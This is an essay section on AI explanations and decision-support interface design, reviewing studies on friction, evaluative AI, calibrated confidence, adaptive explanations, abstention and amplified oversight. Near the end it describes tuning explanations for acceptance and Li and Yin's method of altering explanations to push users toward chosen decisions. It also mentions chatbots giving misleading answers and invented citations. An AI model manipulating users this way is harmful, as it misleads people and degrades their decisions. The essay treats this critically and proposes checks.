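### Do explanations have to let people check the answer?

Hullman, Guo and Ustun object to Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer. They accept something close to this claim for users who know nothing about the task or the AI. Such users have no basis for judging an explanation, so to help them, it would have to state outright how likely the answer is to be right. But users with some knowledge can combine an explanation with what they already know. Whether that helps depends on how well their knowledge fits the information in the explanation, and on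 how they already fall short of the ideal.

In the running example, a convincing explanation doesn't let the user verify the AI's advice, because the AI is often wrong even when it gives one. But a user who takes the explanation into account still does better than the AI or the user would alone, so it is too strong to say that explanations help only when they let users verify the advice.

The objection is less effective against the rest of the claim. It assumes that a verifiable explanation contains information about the truth beyond what is in the case. But the maze route, one of Fok and Weld's main examples, contains none; anyone could find it by studying the maze, so it only saves them work. Fok and Weld also allow that an explanation can help by exposing a serious flaw, like the mark outside the lung. They think this rarely happens, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible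 reasons. Even when the reasons are visibly bad, the answer may still be right, and the user has to solve the problem from scratch anyway.

The hotel-review results don't resolve the disagreement because the two papers define success differently. Heatmaps didn't let people verify whether a review was fake, but people who saw them did 10 points better, which is a benefit by Hullman, Guo and Ustun's standard. Those people were still right only about 72% of the time, though, and Fok and Weld ask whether people with explanations can do better than both the AI alone and themselves alone. The house-price highlights come closer to a counterexample, since they helped people more than the AI's estimate alone did, even though nobody could use them to verify a price. But those gains were measured against people's own first guesses, so they don't show whether anyone did better than the AI.

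## What does each view imply for interface design?

Designers have to choose an interface before researchers settle whether users are biased, and each diagnosis calls for a different design. If people accept explained advice as a shortcut, the designer should interrupt them. If they are drawing an inference, they need better evidence. If they skip checking because it is too much work, the designer can make it easier or reward it. And if they follow the AI about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, they need explanations that look different when the advice is bad.

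Anything that makes people warier will tend to cut acceptance of wrong advice, so the designer also has to look at what happens to right advice. In the running example, the AI is right in 240 of the 380 disagreements and wrong in 140. Suppose a new interface lowers acceptance of right advice in these disagreements by a share *r*, and acceptance of wrong advice by a share *w*. Then

change in right decisions = 140*w* − 240*r*.

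If acceptance of correct advice falls by 10 percentage points, acceptance of wrong advice has to fall by more than 17 points for the user to benefit overall.

### Interrupting the shortcut

The simplest interruptions are the forcing designs that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested in the meals experiment. With these designs, people accepted wrong advice less often, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

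In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that such designs don't go far enough, because the user still gets one recommendation and a case for it. He imagines two friends with equally good judgment. One, Bluster, always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. The other, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose between them, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He proposes that AI systems work like Prudence, and calls this *evaluative AI*.

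His prototype helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion. It marks three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can also check the evidence for and against melanoma. Because the prototype doesn't recommend a diagnosis, the doctor can't accept a recommendation merely because it comes with reasons.

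The shortlist is still a kind of advice, and a hurried doctor could take another shortcut by picking the diagnosis with the most items in its favour. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his design is unlikely to save mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the user is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes a similar scope and gives medicine, law and critical infrastructure as examples.

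In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested an interface that showed how strongly each piece of evidence counted for or against a hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and relied on the AI less. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who got recommendations. Since their accuracy still rose, they presumably gained more from rejecting wrong advice than they lost from rejecting correct advice.

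Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three milder interruptions. They asked 400 American crowd workers to answer two hard law school admission questions and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two photographed jars. Participants answered, saw advice and reasoning from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and chose between them at random. One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder at the end to verify it, and a third saw highlights on the words the model had generated with low confidence. The last group saw the argument without the answer and had to work out which answer it supported.

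The table covers the law school questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Unsure words highlighted | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted right advice** | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| **Accepted wrong advice** | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

All three changes reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice, though those drops were not statistically significant. If acceptance shifted by the same amounts in the running example, highlighting would lead to about 8 fewer right decisions per 1,000 cases, leaving out the answer to about 7 more, and the reminder to about 29 more.

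This is too little evidence to conclude that every AI needs a reminder. Across the two tasks, Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted, and this was the only significant improvement. It was based on two questions, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of related studies, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they covered.

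In the jar task, the group without the final answer had to finish a calculation to get the AI's estimate, and many didn't finish it. Compared with people who saw plain advice, this group moved less often towards both helpful estimates (67% against 91%) and unhelpful ones (57% against 85%). They also took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess.

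### Giving users better evidence

If users are reasoning sensibly from poor information, friction gives them more time to think without adding any information. The obvious information to add is how well the AI has performed on different types of case.

Suppose half of the 1,000 cases in the running example are routine and half are unusual. The AI is right on 95% of the routine cases and 65% of the unusual ones, so its overall record is still 80%. The user is right on 70% of both. A user who knows only the AI's overall record should always follow it and will get 800 right. If the interface also states the AI's accuracy on each type of case, which takes one sentence, the user should follow it only on routine cases and will get 475 + 350 = 825 right. That gain of 25 is nearly as large as the 32 right decisions that the ideal user gained from the explanations.

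A confidence score can serve the same purpose case by case if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers shown at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. As the flight example showed, designers may need to check calibration separately for each kind of prediction.

Blanchard and colleagues report some support for this kind of specific information. In one study they reviewed, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors on three tasks. In another, researchers made a language model's explanations reflect the model's actual confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

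The second study bears on designers' common habit of presenting every rationale in the same assured style. Interfaces should make it clear when a rationale has weak support. In the running example, users found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. If honest presentation cut this to 30% without making the explanations for right answers any less convincing, the ideal user would get 874 cases right instead of 832, even though the AI would be no more accurate.

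### When should a system explain, or advise at all?

A designer may not need to show an explanation every time. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) showed people different explanations depending on how much each person trusted the AI. Laypeople answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from lists of symptoms. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

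Doctors' trust in the AI predicted what they did when they disagreed with it on the next case. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% at lower levels. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at higher levels.

The researchers therefore showed an argument for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it only when trust was above 8. In a test on science questions with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, 30 people got this treatment and 30 got no explanations.

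| When user and AI disagreed | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted right advice, low trust** | 34.9% | 55.6% |
| **Accepted wrong advice, high trust** | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| **Final answer right, low or high trust** | 58.4% | 67.8% |

No single row of acceptance figures shows whether people made fewer errors, since more acceptance at low trust could include more wrong advice. But over the low- and high-trust cases together, the rates of rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice added up to 83.5 points without explanations and 68.2 with them, so people were not just trading one error for the other.

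In a related experiment with a simulated AI, showing supporting arguments on every case made doctors' decisions worse. A forced 10-second pause after the advice also reduced acceptance of wrong advice when trust was high. People who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the wait may have caused part of the effect attributed to the argument. The groups are also hard to compare because an explanation can change a user's later trust, so the people who reached low trust in one group may have differed from those who reached it in the other.

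A product would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it, which is difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason estimated trust from users' and the AI's past answers, and their estimates correlated only moderately (0.25 to 0.51) with the trust that new users reported.

The AI could also give no advice when it is likely to be wrong. If it advised only on the routine cases above, the user would make 825 right decisions without having to remember any rates. This works only if users keep accepting the advice they do get.

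*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 participants and eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and this group saw "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

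Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 53.3% with the selective AI and 38.2% with the AI that always advised. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be chance. The contrast between the two kinds of user was significant (p = .016). The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. After the selective and constant conditions first differed, the experts' acceptance on decisions they had initially got wrong was 67.2% with the selective AI and 41.4% with constant advice.

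Experts also reported less mental burden with the selective AI, but the researchers estimated that this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 extra percentage points. More importantly for a designer, all the advice was right, so the experiment shows that silence can keep confident users listening to good advice, but not whether they would also accept more bad advice. The researchers also picked the silent cases at random, so participants could not use silence to tell where the AI was weak.

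### Making checks cheaper

An employer can pay people for independent decisions, with the mixed results described earlier, but an interface designer has more control over how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice. Linking to sources is one way to reduce that effort, but most of Theta's users never opened a link.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested showing people the evidence behind an AI's advice. The study is part of research on *amplified oversight*, in which people use AI to help them supervise other AI systems. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers divided the workers into ten groups of about 72 and showed different groups different parts of this output. The main results are for 280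 sentences on which the assistant was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time.

People who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone (p = .009). On the sentences it had judged incorrectly, the two groups did not measurably differ (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict scored 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than people working alone where it was wrong (p < .001). This gain and loss roughly cancelled out, so total accuracy rose only for people who saw the quotations without a verdict.

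Both views can explain this result. The shortcut view can point to the fact that people couldn't defer to a verdict they hadn't seen, and the cost-of-checking view to the time people saved by not having to find the quotations themselves. The quotations were also evidence from outside the sentence, so even an ideal user could learn from them.

One group saw a full argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". This resembles evaluative AI, though participants could not choose which possibilities to explore. Showing both arguments didn't help participants when the assistant was right or harm them when it was wrong. Balanced arguments are apparently not enough to help readers who can't tell which is better.

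Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adjusting the assistance as users improve. In a later round, individuals from the same pool of workers were right on 82.7% of the full set of sentences when working alone, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped workers on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate overall.

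### Finding the problem before choosing the explanation

A pilot without explanations can help a designer avoid solving the wrong problem. Users answer each case alone, see only the AI's recommendation, and then answer again. If the designer knows the right answers, they can then calculate the two losses that Guo and colleagues defined.

If most of the loss comes from users following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), telling them how accurate it is may be enough to correct this. If most comes from users following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss), the interface needs to help them tell good advice from bad.

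Designers can test explanations separately, with little effort, before building the full interface. They collect explanations for right and wrong answers, shuffle them, and ask typical users how well each one justifies its answer. Theta's explanations would have failed this test, because people rated them equally highly for right and wrong answers. If the ratings don't differ, the explanations seem unlikely to help users tell good advice from bad, though a difference would not guarantee better decisions.

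### What if the AI is far more accurate than its users?

The shortcut view and the inference view imply opposite design choices when an AI is much more accurate than its users. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases and the user in 600, with independent errors. They disagree in 420 cases, and the AI is right in 360 of those. With a plain interface, the user accepts 90% of the right advice in these disagreements and 80% of the wrong advice. If the designer makes the user write down a reason before accepting any advice, these rates fall to 80% and 50%.

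| | Plain interface | With friction | Always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted, of 360** | 324 | 288 | 360 |
| **Wrong advice accepted, of 60** | 48 | 30 | 60 |
| **Right decisions, all 1,000 cases** | 876 | 858 | 900 |

Friction prevents more than a third of the accepted errors but also loses 18 right decisions. An experimenter who counted only the errors would call it a success. Friction does make the user better at telling good advice from bad, in the sense that acceptance of wrong advice falls three times as far as acceptance of right advice. But because there is so much more right advice than wrong, it would have to fall more than six times as far for the errors prevented to outnumber the right decisions lost.

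If every wrong decision is equally bad, the designer should leave out the friction and encourage the user to accept more of the AI's advice. Miller allows for this, saying that recommendations may be the best approach for decisions at scale. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may not be a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

But an interface that encourages users to accept every answer leaves them with nothing to do. Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest instead letting people decide the cases where the assistant is unsure. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people working alone was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure, the majority vote was right more often, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 and keeping the assistant's verdict on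 the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also had the quotations.

Both figures may make the approach look slightly better than it is. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off from a range that worked well on the same sentences, and they compared the group that had help with ratings from an earlier round, before some participants had practised. Still, the approach puts human effort where it has the best chance of improving on the AI. It works only if the confidence score falls when the AI is likely to be wrong, and if people's accuracy doesn't fall as far as the AI's on those cases.

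### How do stakes and responsibility change the choice?

Whether high stakes justify friction, as is often assumed, depends on which mistakes do harm. Suppose the cases in the last table are patients and that, when the doctor and the AI disagree, the AI's right advice is split evenly between "ill" and "healthy", as is its wrong advice. Accepting a wrong "healthy" sends an ill patient home, and so does rejecting a right "ill". The patient is just as badly off whether the doctor followed the AI or overruled it.

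Adding friction to every recommendation would lead to 9 more missed illnesses, even though it reduces acceptance of wrong advice. Adding it only when the AI says "healthy" would lead to 9 fewer missed illnesses, but 18 more healthy people would get unnecessary tests. That is worth doing if a missed illness is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary test. Adding friction only when the AI says "ill" would lead to 18 more missed illnesses and 9 fewer unnecessary tests.

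The company that builds the system may weigh these outcomes differently from the patient. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company may worry more about doctors who accept its AI's mistakes, because it could be liable for them. That gives the company a reason to add friction to every recommendation, including the "ill" recommendations where friction harms patients. A hospital choosing an interface should therefore ask how it affects patients' outcomes, as well as how often doctors accept the AI's errors.

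Companies can't always pass responsibility to the user by adding a warning. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer asking about a fare has less time and knowledge to check the answer than the airline does, so the airline should do more of the checking or put the relevant policy next to the answer. Lawyers, by contrast, are paid to check, and courts have sanctioned them for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented.

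In education, getting the right answer to an exercise may matter little. Bo and colleagues warn that students who rely on AI advice may fail to develop their own skills. A teacher could reasonably choose an interface that withholds the answer, even if it lowers scores on the exercise, provided students learn more from it.

### What happens if designers tune explanations for acceptance?

All this advice assumes that the designer wants better decisions. Acceptance is much easier to measure, since it doesn't require knowing the right answers, and a company might keep whichever style of explanation gets users to accept the most advice.

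In the running example, that would mostly make explanations for wrong answers more convincing. Of the 80 explanations the user finds unconvincing in the 380 disagreements, 56 support wrong answers. If tuning made explanations for wrong answers convincing 90% of the time, as those for right answers already are, a convincing explanation would no longer be evidence that the advice is right.

A user who kept following every convincing explanation would now accept the AI's advice in 342 disagreements instead of 300, which the company would see as a 14% improvement. But the user's right decisions would fall from 832 to 790. A user who found out about the tuning could ignore the explanations and always follow the AI, which would give 800 right decisions, still 32 fewer than before the tuning.

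Designing for high user ratings is not much safer. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people rated the plain advice as more helpful than any of the three alternatives, but on the law school questions they also accepted wrong advice most often when it was plain.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) model how people combine an AI's recommendations and explanations when they decide, then use the model to alter the explanations so that people move towards a chosen decision. The method doesn't require access to the AI, so someone who controlled only the interface could use it. They also cite earlier work in which people agreed with an AI more when its explanations matched their own reasons for a decision. A designer might match explanations to users' reasoning to make them easier to follow, but if the system does this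 for right and wrong answers alike, the match is no longer a sign that the advice is good.

The experiments on trust suggest that the same knowledge of users could help them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users when a system adapts to their trust. Disclosure alone would not show whether the adaptation helps, so a company can also keep a set of cases with known answers, test each new style of explanation on them, and drop any style that raises acceptance without improving decisions.
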